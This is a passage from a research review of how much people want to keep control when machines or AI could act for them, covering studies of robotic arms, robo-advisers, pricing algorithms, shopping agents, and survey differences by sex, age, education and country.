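Other users leave the automation on but override it. Some enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten to make the pump deliver more insulin. This may be sensible if the user has information the software lacks, such as how her body reacts to pizza. It can also push her glucose dangerously low if the software was already bringing it down. The trial compared whole systems, so its results don't show how often people are right to intervene.

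### Robotic arms and the pleasure of doing it yourself

Robotic arms provide much clearer evidence of attachment to control. Some people who use power wheelchairs have limited use of their hands, and a robotic arm can reach and grasp for them. Steering one with a joystick is laborious because the user has to switch between modes for moving the arm, turning the wrist and closing the gripper, but software can take over the fiddly parts.

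Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, asked ten people to prepare popcorn for cooking with a robotic arm. With help from the software, the task took about five and a half minutes. With only the joystick, it took nearly 16 minutes and required about ten times as many mode changes and more mental effort. Seven of the ten still preferred using only the joystick. The other three preferred a setup that let them ask for help at any point.

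They talked about independence and accomplishment. One said the robot's hand was not their own, "but it is that my hand is on the joystick". Another repeated a father's lesson that if the machine does the work, "you have not done nothing but sit down". Both valued doing the task themselves, though neither expected a better result from the joystick.

This group was probably unusually attached to control. The researchers recruited them at a sports event for veterans in wheelchairs, which attracts competitive people, and most had better use of their arms than people who own a robotic arm. Several could already pour a drink unaided. They also tried each method only once, when using a robot was still a novelty.

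Preferences were more evenly split in a second study. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, tested 12 people on two kitchen tasks. Six preferred sharing control with the software, five preferred the joystick and one had no preference. Sharing control made the tasks easier and raised success rates. For instance, people opened a cabinet in 39 percent of attempts with the joystick alone and in more than 90 percent with shared control.

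Some people chose the joystick because the software occasionally failed to find a path for the arm. Others enjoyed getting better with the joystick and tried to beat the software's time. One participant expected the novelty to wear off and imagined preferring the software when fetching a drink for a friend. Nobody in either study had to keep using the option they chose, so a smaller share would probably still insist on the joystick after a year of daily use.

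Nine of the 12 participants said they would try a task with the robotic arm before asking a caregiver, especially when they were alone or help was hard to get. The arm let them keep personal control because they could do the task themselves instead of having a caregiver do it. They felt differently about bathing and dressing, and one thought personal care might need a human "for emotional reasons".

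## Do investors and shoppers want to make the final decision?

Many investors will let software manage their money, and few who do later take back control. People are more willing to use an algorithm when they can overrule it, though overruling it sometimes leaves them much worse off. Shoppers let companies collect regular bills without asking each time, but there is less evidence on whether they would let software choose what to buy.

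### What trading cost men and women

Investors who pick their own shares keep manual control of a job that an index fund could do. An index fund holds the shares in a market index, charges very little, and usually does better after costs than people who try to pick winners.

In *Boys will be Boys*, Barber and Odean (2001) examined the accounts of more than 35,000 households at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1997. Men traded 45 percent more than women. Trading lowered men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72.

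The difference was larger among single people. According to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, a press release on an earlier version of the paper, single men traded 67 percent more than single women. A husband's account may partly reflect his wife's choices, so single people probably give a better comparison of men and women.

Barber and Odean attributed men's more frequent trading to overconfidence. They had no measure of each investor's confidence, so they relied on psychological research showing that men are more overconfident than women about finance. A man who overrates his skill at picking stocks trades often because he mistakenly expects to profit, which is an instrumental reason. A man who simply likes making the decisions may trade just as often and lose just as much, so the two would look the same in the broker's records.

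*Boys will still be boys* (Cueva, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues, 2019) measured people's confidence directly, paying them for accuracy, before they traded in a simulated market. Men were more confident and traded more, but the difference in confidence explained none of the difference in trading. Risk aversion, financial literacy and competitiveness didn't seem to explain it either. This makes attachment to control a more plausible explanation, but some other difference between men and women could be responsible.

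Trading is also a poor measure of control. A woman who bought five shares in 1991 and never sold them barely traded, yet she made every decision herself. Many of these investors probably had no idea how much their trading cost them, so their losses aren't a control premium in the sense used in the lottery experiments.

### Handing over a portfolio

The choice to use a robo-adviser is a better test. A robo-adviser is software that recommends a mix of investments and often buys and sells them too.

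In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied 82,526 clients of the investment company Vanguard, where Utkus worked. These clients had managed their own investments until they signed up for Vanguard's robo-advising service between 2015 and 2017. A human adviser first explained the plan and could adjust it within limits. Once the client agreed, the software traded automatically.

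| Average client | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in index funds | 47% | 83% |
| Wealth in international funds | 10% | 32% |
| Wealth in cash | 22% | 1% |
| Yearly charges on funds | 0.19% | 0.09% |

The service itself cost up to 0.30 percent a year, so many clients paid more in total. They still did better for the risk they took, mainly because their portfolios became less risky, not because they earned more.

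Only 31 percent of people who had shown interest in the service signed up, but fewer than 5 percent of clients left each year. Men and women left at similar rates. Clients logged in more often than before but eventually spent about half an hour less on the website each month. They seem to have moved from making the decisions to checking them.

Some of the 69 percent who didn't sign up may have disliked the fee or the plan, so we can't assume they all wanted to keep control. Other people who manage their own money may have had no alternative. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, found that when a large American robo-adviser lowered its minimum account balance, more middle-class investors joined, though poor people did not.

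It is unclear whether robo-advisers reach the people who need them most. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024), a later study of the Vanguard service, found that the investors who gained most were more likely to join and to stay. But *New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) describes a lending platform where those who most needed help were the least likely to use it. Vanguard's human advisers may explain some of the difference, since clients were more likely to sign up if an adviser had scheduled an appointment with them in the month they started enrolling.

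### Do investors mind that it is software?

People who have to delegate their investing don't seem to mind much whether a human or an algorithm does it. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults chose whether to tie their pay to the results of a human fund manager or an algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. Contrary to earlier research on algorithm aversion, they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the human manager after mistakes. They were slow to switch to the algorithm because they had trouble telling skill from luck. The results don't show whether they would rather have invested the money themselves.

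People may also expect to dislike software more than they actually do. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, who followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional, probably because they doubted the AI's ability until they saw its advice. Some of the patients who preferred a doctor to an equally accurate AI may have had the same doubt.

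Vanguard's clients nevertheless valued having a human to talk to. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) studied clients whom Vanguard had assigned to advisers by workload, which made the assignment close to random. In normal markets, clients whose adviser had a good record of keeping clients were about 23 percent less likely to quit. The adviser mattered even more in turbulent markets. These advisers didn't manage the portfolio, so their clients weren't staying to have a human make the investment decisions.

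Greig and colleagues think part of the explanation is that people dislike dealing with an algorithm. Even among experienced clients, who already knew how well the software performed, a good adviser reduced quitting by about 21 percent. But the advisers also helped with tax and estate planning, and clients may have stayed for that.

Better explanations of the software's advice don't seem to adequately replace a human. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran a trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser. Some saw graphs explaining how their answers had led to the recommended level of risk. The explanations did not produce the rise in acceptance that earlier research had predicted.

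### What happens when investors keep the final say

Some robo-advisers only make recommendations. An Indian broker gave its clients a free tool that proposed a new portfolio and could place all the necessary trades at once, but only after the client clicked to approve them. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) compared users of the tool with other clients.

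The two groups were similar in age and trading experience, and 71 percent of each were men. But users had more money with the broker and traded more, averaging 186 trades over the study compared with 122. The tool therefore appealed to people who were already closely involved in managing their investments. They seem to have wanted help with their decisions while still making them themselves. The median user tried the tool only once.

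The benefits depended on how many stocks people already owned. Those with only one or two roughly doubled that number, on average, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. But only about 38 percent of people with fewer than three stocks added any after seeing the advice, although this group most needed to diversify. People who already held more than ten stocks traded more after using the tool, with no effect on their average performance.

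Active investors might have changed their portfolios anyway, so D'Acunto and colleagues also compared clients who answered the broker's marketing calls and tried the tool during the call with clients who were called the same day but didn't pick up. The results were similar to the earlier ones, which makes it more likely that the tool caused the changes.

Investors can keep the final say and give up very little in returns. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* examines a robo-adviser for long-term savings that alerts investors when their portfolios have drifted too far from their targets and lets them decide whether to act. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* reports that more than 18,000 people subscribed and another 20,000 looked at the service and declined it. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings, stayed closer to their targets and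 earned higher returns. Full automation would have earned them only slightly more.

On the lending platform, by contrast, investors often did worse when they stepped in. They tended to adjust how much they used the robo-adviser based on its recent results, which may reflect luck more than skill. The savers were responding to an alert about their own portfolio and had a target to return to. How much people lose by keeping control probably depends on what prompts them to use it.

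### A pricing algorithm with and without an override

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much difference an override makes. In the experiment, 300 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam played competing sellers for real money.

Two sellers set prices for the same product, which cost them nothing to make. Sixty simulated buyers would each pay up to 4 points. The cheaper seller got all the buyers, and if their prices were equal, they split the buyers evenly. If both charged 4, each earned 120 points a round. A seller who charged 3 while the other charged 4 earned 180 points, but only until the other responded.

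The algorithm had learned in simulations to keep prices high. It started at a price of 4 and stayed there as long as both sellers charged 4. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. A rival who undercut it could earn 180 points in one round and 30 in the next, or 210 in total, compared with 240 for charging 4 twice. Participants practised against the algorithm. Those who could use it also saw how well it had performed in an earlier experiment.

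A hundred people set every price themselves. Another hundred could hand all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each of five games, with no way to intervene until the game ended. The last hundred could have the algorithm recommend prices, which they could change in every round. On average, about 53 percent used the algorithm when they could not intervene, and 82 percent used it when they could override it. Both shares fell as the games went on.

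The override clearly made people more willing to use the algorithm, but this doesn't prove that they valued control for its own sake. They lost nothing by receiving recommendations, so even someone who cared only about money might as well see them.

Many people then ignored the advice. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, people followed it between 50 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases. More people used the algorithm than when they had to hand over the decision completely, but multiplying uptake by these rates suggests that its price took effect about as often, in roughly half of all cases.

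The table shows average profits per round.

| Who used the algorithm | No override | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 120 each | 69 each |
| One seller | 57 for the user, 95 for the other | 61 for each |
| Neither seller | 50 each | 70 each |

Pairs who both used the algorithm earned 43 percent less if they could override it, but their customers benefited from lower prices. In the last game, the average market price was 3.1 when people set all prices themselves, about 2.7 when they could hand pricing over to the algorithm completely, and 2.2 when they could override it.

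Without an override, using the algorithm earned more on average whatever the other seller did. Someone who set prices by hand against it gave up about 25 points a round, or a fifth of their possible profit. That is a far larger share than the 5 percent people paid to choose between equally good lotteries, but the motive may have been different. In about a third of the games between a person and the algorithm, the person repeatedly undercut it, even though cooperating would have earned more. Normann and colleagues think these people wanted to outperform the other seller. People with that motive need manual control to act on it, but they don't necessarily value control for its own sake.

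### Pensions, index funds and bills

Outside the laboratory, people leave many financial decisions to others. In 2012, Britain began requiring employers to enrol most workers in a pension automatically, and about nine in ten stay in. Most also leave their money in the scheme's default fund.

Some of them may never have thought about whether they are happy to delegate, because opting out or choosing another fund takes effort and many people never get round to it. Still, people who feel strongly about keeping control ought to be willing to fill in a short form.

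Sweden's experience suggests that people's wish to choose can depend on encouragement. When the government introduced a pension scheme with hundreds of funds in 2000, it ran a large campaign urging people to pick their own, and about two thirds did. Within a few years, fewer than one in ten new savers did. These new savers were mostly young and had little money at stake, so they also had less reason to choose.

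Even people who manage their own investments delegate part of the job. Vanguard's clients already had almost half their wealth in index funds before they signed up for the robo-adviser. They had chosen the funds but left the choice of companies to an index.

Automatic bill payments involve even less loss of control. A household that pays for electricity by direct debit has already chosen the supplier and can cancel the debit, and only the payment itself is automatic. People also forget subscriptions they no longer want, so the number of automatic payments overstates how many they would approve if asked.

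### Letting software shop

Shopping differs from investing because the software needs information about the customer's tastes. Most investors want higher returns and less risk, which an algorithm can calculate. A shopper may want a quiet hotel or shoes that go with a particular coat.

An experiment with lotteries suggests that this difference matters. According to a project summary by TWI, an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, most people were happy to let an algorithm choose for them if it picked the lottery with the highest average payout. Noticeably fewer would use one that tried to infer their preferences from their earlier choices. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason. People may doubt that software can work out what they want, or dislike having it guess.

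The travel surveys described earlier fit this pattern, since more people wanted AI to watch hotel prices than were comfortable with it planning their route. But someone comfortable with either task could still refuse to let the software pay.

A spending limit would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the traveller to Rome lets her agent spend up to 100 euros without asking. She can't lose more than that, but she may still get a hotel room above a nightclub. The limit may be all she needs for a repeat order of printer paper, but she would probably want to see which hotel the agent has chosen before it pays.

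The companies behind the flight purchase in November 2026 built in that kind of confirmation. The agent searched and handled the paperwork, but the user made the final decision. Even if millions of people shop this way, their purchases won't show that they are willing to let software decide what to buy.

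## Which groups within a country hold on to control most?

No group holds on to control most firmly in every field. In most surveys, women are less willing than men to hand tasks to machines, yet men pay more to keep a choice when it can't improve the expected result. These findings are compatible if people who refuse machines in surveys do so mostly because they worry about what the machines will do, rather than because they are especially attached to control.

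### Refusing AI and wanting control

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults on how much they would let AI assist with their daily tasks and whether they would like more control over its use in their lives.

| Group | Would not let AI assist at all | Want more control | Comfortable with their control | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
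| Men | 22% | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Women | 31% | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| Ages 18–29 | 23% | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Ages 65 and over | 36% | 59% | 7% | 32% |
| Postgraduate degree | 14% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| High school or less | 36% | 51% | 17% | 31% |

People with postgraduate degrees are the least likely to refuse AI and the most likely to want more control over it. Women refuse AI more often than men, but about equal shares of each want more control. These patterns suggest that wanting control doesn't explain why some groups refuse AI more than others.

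The matching figures for the youngest and oldest adults are misleading, because nearly a third of the oldest weren't sure. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89 percent of people 65 or older wanted more control, compared with 67 percent of people under 30. Older people may want more control because they feel they currently have less. About 74 percent of them felt they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, compared with 42 percent of the youngest group. Leaving out the undecided also shrinks the education gap from 18 points to about 7.

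A respondent who said she wanted more control over AI may not have meant manual control. She could have been thinking of a button that turns off AI summaries in a search engine, or of stricter rules on her data.

### Women refuse more, but men pay more

In surveys, women are usually more reluctant than men to hand over control, though the gap is modest. It was 7 points for fully self-driving cars in the Michigan survey, 6 points for confidence in medical AI among hospital patients, and 9 points for refusing AI's help in the Pew survey. In *Robots at your doorstep*, Said, Aeschliman and Stathopoulos (2023) asked 692 Americans to choose between delivery by truck and by various machines. Women were less keen on the machines, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.058).

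The gap between men and women has exceptions. *When Trust Collides* (2025) cites research in which women accepted AI's shopping recommendations more readily than men. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, women were more afraid of machines revolting, while men were more anxious about interacting with AI and losing their jobs to it. The gap also tends to disappear among people who already own or use the product. Men and women were about equally likely to leave lane-keeping systems on and to stay with Vanguard's robo-adviser, although people who dislike automation may never have bought the car or joined the service.

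In the lottery experiment, men would pay an average of 34 points more than women to make the choice themselves, when the average for everyone was 67 (Freundt, Herz and Kopp 2026, *Online Appendix*). After adjusting for age, income, education, nationality and willingness to take risks, among other things, the gap was still 33 points, or about 2.5 percent of the lottery's average value. Individuals varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of 191 points. Sex, age, income, education and family circumstances together explained only about 1 percent of the variation, so many women would pay more than most men.

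Survey answers reflect both the results people expect and how much they value choosing for its own sake, while the lottery experiment isolates the second. Women could therefore refuse more machines than men because they expect worse results from them, even if men care more about choosing for its own sake.

Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation. Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. Asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, women gave an average rating of 4.87 out of ten and men gave 4.38, according to NDTV. Women were also more risk-averse in general. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that among people willing to take a gamble, men and women saw AI as about equally risky.

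The same researchers then varied the odds that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As the odds worsened, women's support for companies adopting AI fell faster than men's. Women were more sceptical than men only when the outcome was uncertain (Northeastern University, 2026). This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the risk themselves. However, they measured support for companies using AI, which is different from willingness to hand one's own task to it.

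Men and women don't seem to differ in their specific fear of losing control either. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up half of the 1,400 people who worried that AI would reduce human agency, and about 11 percent of each sex in that group used generative AI frequently. But among people worried about AI's effect on mental health, 24 percent of men and 12 percent of women were frequent users.

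Women also have no reason to expect trouble supervising a machine. In a simulator study by Li, Blythe and colleagues (2022), *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, 33 women and 43 men took over from an automated car to avoid a stationary vehicle. Most measures showed no significant difference, and women reacted slightly faster and steered slightly more steadily.

### Other explanations for the reversal

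The lottery players were handing their choice to another person, while the surveys mostly asked about machines. Men may particularly dislike another person deciding for them. Comparing men and women in the coin-toss version would give a first indication of whether they do.

Men may also respond to gambles differently from women. In *Gender differences in "optimistic" information processing in uncertain decisions*, men raised the price they would pay for a gamble more than women did as they came to think a win was more likely. If men in the lottery experiment felt luckier when they chose for themselves, they would have paid more because they mistakenly thought choosing improved their odds, not because they valued choosing itself. Most of Bartling and colleagues' participants wouldn't pay to roll their own dice, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

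Familiarity may also help explain why women see more risk in AI than men do. Women are less familiar with AI tools, according to Fortune (2026), and in the Pew survey 41 percent of women had heard a lot about AI, compared with 53 percent of men. Unfamiliar tools probably seem riskier, and practice might remove the unfamiliarity.

A single experiment could test most of this. Researchers would give the same people a real task to keep or delegate, randomly assign a person or an AI system as the delegate, and guarantee some participants an equally good result whether they keep the task or delegate it. If perceived risk explains women's refusals, their extra reluctance should disappear under the guarantee. If men mainly mind other people deciding, the extra amount they pay to keep control should be smaller when the delegate is an AI system. Barber and Odean's trading records don't show investors'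 motives, so they can't settle the matter.

### How much of the age gap is exposure?

Older people accept less automation in most surveys, but the pattern is less consistent than for sex. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), older people trusted AI more than younger people and were more willing to adopt it. Older patients are also more willing to let a doctor decide for them, so they don't seem to have a general wish to keep control.

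Exposure to AI probably explains a good part of the gap. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of people 65 or older said they interacted with AI less than several times a week, compared with 26 percent of people under 30. Among these infrequent users, 62 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42 percent of people who used it several times a day. If using AI causes that difference, the nine-point gap in concern between the oldest and youngest groups would shrink by about five points if the oldest used AI as often as the youngest. This is probably an overestimate, because worried people avoid AI.

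Declining ability may make people more willing to give up control, since a driver whose eyesight is failing has more to gain from a car that helps. Some research has found older people more accepting of driver assistance. In Said and colleagues' experiment, older people were less keen on deliveries by driverless vehicles, drones and pavement robots than by truck, but no less keen on deliveries by a two-legged robot. The researchers suspect that older people liked having the two-legged robot bring the parcel to the door. If so, their objections depend on what the machine does for them, which suggests an instrumental motive.

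A single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a particular period. Following the same people for years would help, as would checking whether the age gap in refusal has grown since 2022, because the age gap in awareness has roughly doubled. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points among adults under 30 and by 13 among those 65 or older, according to Pew Research Center.

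Young people have reservations about giving up control. Fifty-seven percent of those under 30 were highly concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, compared with 46 percent of those 65 or older. The heaviest users seem to be the most worried about losing skills.

Age made no clear difference in the lottery experiment, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gap between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old.

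### Education and income

More educated people are more open to machines in most surveys, but they are no more likely to defer to others. Patients with more schooling want a larger say in their treatment, and postgraduates are the keenest to have more control over AI. They were more likely than people with a high-school education or less to rate AI's benefits to society as high (a third against a fifth), and also more likely to rate its risks as high (61 percent against 51). They may feel better able to use AI and to notice when it goes wrong.

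Education and income had no clear effect on what people paid to choose between lotteries. The survey differences by education and income therefore probably come from knowledge and confidence, and there is little sign that educated or wealthy people value choosing more for its own sake.

### Skilled workers and experienced users

Experience with a task is different from experience with the technology that might take it over. Judging by riders in driverless cars, using the technology reduces people's fear of it more than it reduces their wish for an override.

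Skilled workers know things about the task that a survey respondent doesn't, and they may also lose status or a job to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes complaints from Formula 1 drivers about AI helping to decide how their engines deploy power at critical moments. A driver may know that the software will misjudge a corner, and he may also resent it for taking over part of the skill that made him famous.

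Health professionals in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* had high average scores for both trust in AI (4.12) and perceived risk (3.92). Perceived risk reduced their intention to use AI more than any other factor. They worried about errors in serious cases such as cancer, about privacy, and about who would be legally responsible. These are reasonable instrumental concerns, and doctors face legal liability that patients don't. In finance, *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making* cites research linking cautious attitudes to fears of losing jobs and professional autonomy. Those fears have less to do with whether AI makes good decisions.

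Experts accept some kinds of automation. Doctors will hand over paperwork, and fighter pilots accept a system that saves them from crashing. Experts' warnings about how a machine fails deserve more weight than their views on whether it should replace them. Retired pilots or doctors would make a useful comparison because they have the knowledge but no job to lose, although many will still identify with their profession.

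### Personality and driverless cars

In *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles*, Volosin, Kálnay and colleagues (2024) tested whether differences by sex, age and education persist once researchers know more about a person. They surveyed 328 volunteers, nearly all living in Hungary. Of the volunteers, 95 percent had never ridden in a self-driving vehicle. One scale measured how eager they were to use such vehicles, and another their concerns, including about riding in a car with no steering wheel or pedals.

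They then tried to predict both scores in three steps, starting with sex, age, education and the size of the person's home town. Next they added general personality traits, such as conscientiousness, sensation seeking (a taste for new and intense experiences) and the belief that one controls one's own fate. Finally they added attitudes to technology.

| | Demographics only | With personality | With attitudes to technology |
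|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in eagerness explained | 11% | 16% | 43% |
| Variation in concerns explained | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| Effect of sex on eagerness (standardised) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07, not significant |
| Effect of sex on concerns (standardised) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05, not significant |

Women, older people and less educated people were at first less eager and more concerned, but none of these differences remained significant in the last step of the analysis. Attitudes to technology predicted both eagerness and concern, while conscientious people and those low in sensation seeking were still more concerned. Believing that one controls one's own fate made no significant difference.

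This result suggests that the demographic gaps largely reflect attitudes that experience could change, but it doesn't show that sex is irrelevant. If women are warier of cars because they are warier of technology in general, adjusting for that wariness removes the difference that needs explaining. Volosin and colleagues also recruited people through email and social media, and their sample was too small to detect weak effects reliably.

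Risk-takers show the same reversal as men. People who seek intense experiences were less concerned about driverless cars, but people who describe themselves as willing to take risks paid more to keep a choice in the lottery experiment. Conscientious people worried more about the cars but paid no clear premium to choose. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different samples and questionnaires. Still, it fits the view that caution explains much of the refusal in surveys but not why people pay to choose.

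The desire to keep control may be tied to identity. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that, within a country, people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more also placed a higher intrinsic value on choosing.

### The groups compared

| Group | Direction | Strength of evidence | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Refuse machines more often in surveys | Fairly strong; modest gap | Perceived risk, less familiarity |
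| Men | Pay more to keep a choice | Moderate; one experimental method | Intrinsic value, or dislike of another person deciding |
| Older people | Accept less automation in most surveys, but defer more to doctors | Moderate; mixed | Less exposure; cohort effects unclear |
| More educated people | Accept more automation, but want more say | Moderate | Knowledge and confidence |
| People with higher incomes | No clear difference in what they pay to choose | Weak | Unclear |
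| Skilled workers | Keep core tasks, hand over routine ones | Moderate; mostly small or unrepresentative samples | Knowledge, liability, status and jobs |
| Experienced users | Worry less, but still want an override | Moderate; self-selection | Familiarity |
| Conscientious people | Worry more about driverless cars | Weak to moderate | Caution |
| Risk-takers | Worry less about driverless cars, but pay more to choose | Weak to moderate | Less fear, more taste for choosing |

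## Does the wish for control differ between countries and cultures?

People in China, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia say they are more willing to let machines act for them than Americans and western Europeans do. In the largest study, the gap between countries was about twice as wide as the widest gap between men and women. It is much less clear that culture is the cause, because these countries also differ in income, road safety and access to doctors, and almost all of the evidence is about what people say in surveys.

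### Independent and interdependent selves

Cultural psychologists describe two common ways of seeing oneself. Someone with an independent self sees herself as separate from her surroundings, acts on her own goals, and tries to change her surroundings to suit those goals. Someone with an interdependent self feels connected to the people and things around her and is more willing to adjust to them. Earlier research found the independent view more common among European Americans and the interdependent view more common among Chinese people, with African Americans drawing on both. These are averages, and people within each group vary a great deal.

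Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to machines in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. A tool is part of a person's surroundings, so someone with an independent self should want it to wait for instructions. Someone with an interdependent self expects her surroundings to influence her, so she should mind less when a tool acts on its own initiative. On this theory, a traveller with an independent self wants the agent to ask before it rebooks her flight to Rome, while one with an interdependent self is happier to be told afterwards.

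The theory's prediction doesn't depend on how well the machine works, so the theory is about attachment to control. Freundt and Herz found that people who value self-reliance also place more value on choosing, which fits the theory, but they compared people within a country. To test the theory between countries, researchers would have to make sure that people in every country expected equally good results from the machine, which none of the surveys below did.

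### What Americans and Chinese people want from AI

Ge and colleagues first checked that the groups differed in how they saw themselves. They showed 373 people pictures in which arrows of different sizes ran between a person and her environment, and asked which was closest to the ideal. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

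The researchers then gave each of 348 other people one of six short descriptions of a future AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. Participants rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected to it. They also chose between pairs of qualities they might want it to have.

| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
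|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection, out of 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want the AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want it to deal with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

European Americans and Chinese participants differed moderately in their ratings of control, by about half a standard deviation. The gap barely shrank after adjusting for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. But cultural group accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings of control, compared with 17 percent for ratings of connection. African Americans came between the other two groups, as predicted, though their ratings of control didn't differ significantly from those of European Americans.

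Chinese participants also wanted control, since their average was well above the middle of the scale. They differed more from European Americans in the kind of AI they had in mind. Most Chinese participants wanted it to have autonomy and feelings, while most European Americans didn't.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and differed in age, sex and income, that their questions were new, and that they don't know whether the answers predict how people behave with real AI. They asked how important it is for "people" to have control, but few participants will ever run a factory or a wildlife reserve, so the answers mix a wish for personal control with a wish for control by another human. Because different people took the two surveys, the results don't show that individuals with the most interdependent outlook care least about control.

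### What pilots say about automation

Pilots do similar work in similar aircraft everywhere, so they make a better comparison between countries than the general public does. In a survey published in 1997, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt questioned 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations. For the average statement about automation, the share of pilots who agreed was 53 percentage points higher in the nation that agreed most than in the one that agreed least. Answers varied about four times as much between nations as between airlines. Airlines set policies on training and autopilot use, so this suggests that company policy isn't the main influence. But part of the difference may come from the number of groups compared, because 12 nations leave more room for extremes than a few airlines do.

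The same research group later ranked countries by how much their pilots liked and relied on automation. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, reports that Swiss and Scandinavian pilots ranked lowest, and Brazilian, Mexican and Korean pilots highest. The researchers linked this to power distance, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how far people accept that a superior's decisions shouldn't be questioned. They suggested that pilots in some countries may treat the computer as a high-ranking colleague, which they considered clearly inappropriate in many situations, since somebody has to notice when the computer is wrong.

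Their rankings support the link. For the 17 countries in both rankings, the rank correlation between power distance and liking automation is about 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ten countries least keen on automation are the United States, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and six in western Europe, while the seven keenest are Cyprus and six countries in Asia and Latin America. But any other difference between these two groups in the 1990s, such as income or the age of the airlines' fleets, might produce much the same correlation.

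Another popular explanation, also from Hofstede, is uncertainty avoidance, meaning how uneasy people in a country are with unclear situations. But someone who dislikes uncertainty might either welcome a machine that does the same thing every time or refuse one she doesn't understand. Helmreich and colleagues could reproduce this dimension among pilots only by redefining it as a belief in written procedures and in not breaking rules. Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines scored highest on the new version, and their pilots liked automation. All three also scored fairly high on power distance, so the pilots' answers can't show which of the two matters.

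Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002) objected to this approach in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a paper for Boeing. According to Mumaw and Holder's *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?* (2002), Hutchins and colleagues rejected the idea that culture is instilled in a person early in life and then shows in whatever she does. They wanted researchers to study how pilots use the resources around them to decide what to do.

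*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft from Hutchins's research group, raises a related objection to surveys. The researchers interviewed American pilots who were about to start flying a highly automated Airbus. Pilots who had never flown an automated aircraft expressed the same concerns as those who had, such as losing their skills or getting "spoiled", so they must have picked these ideas up from other pilots. The researchers then used the interviews to predict whether 562 pilots at another airline would cluster around one opinion or split into two camps on each of ten survey statements, and were right about nine of them.

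That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the group analysed the survey before making its predictions. Still, it is convincing that a pilot who says she likes automation is partly repeating what pilots around her say, and that only observation on real flights can show how she uses it. The 53-point gap between nations may therefore mostly reflect differences in how pilots talk about automation. The draft can't settle this, because all of its pilots worked for American airlines.

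### Four jobs for AI in 35 countries

The largest study, *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements, which were about using a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health problem, letting an AI teacher teach their child, letting an AI doctor diagnose them, and using an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks. The researchers counted anyone who agreed somewhat or strongly as willing to delegate.

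| Role for AI | Average of countries | Lowest and highest country | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 76% | 51% and 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Mental health adviser | 61% | 33% and 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Teacher | 50% | 25% and 77% | 57% | 43% |
| Doctor | 45% | 26% and 71% | 49% | 35% |

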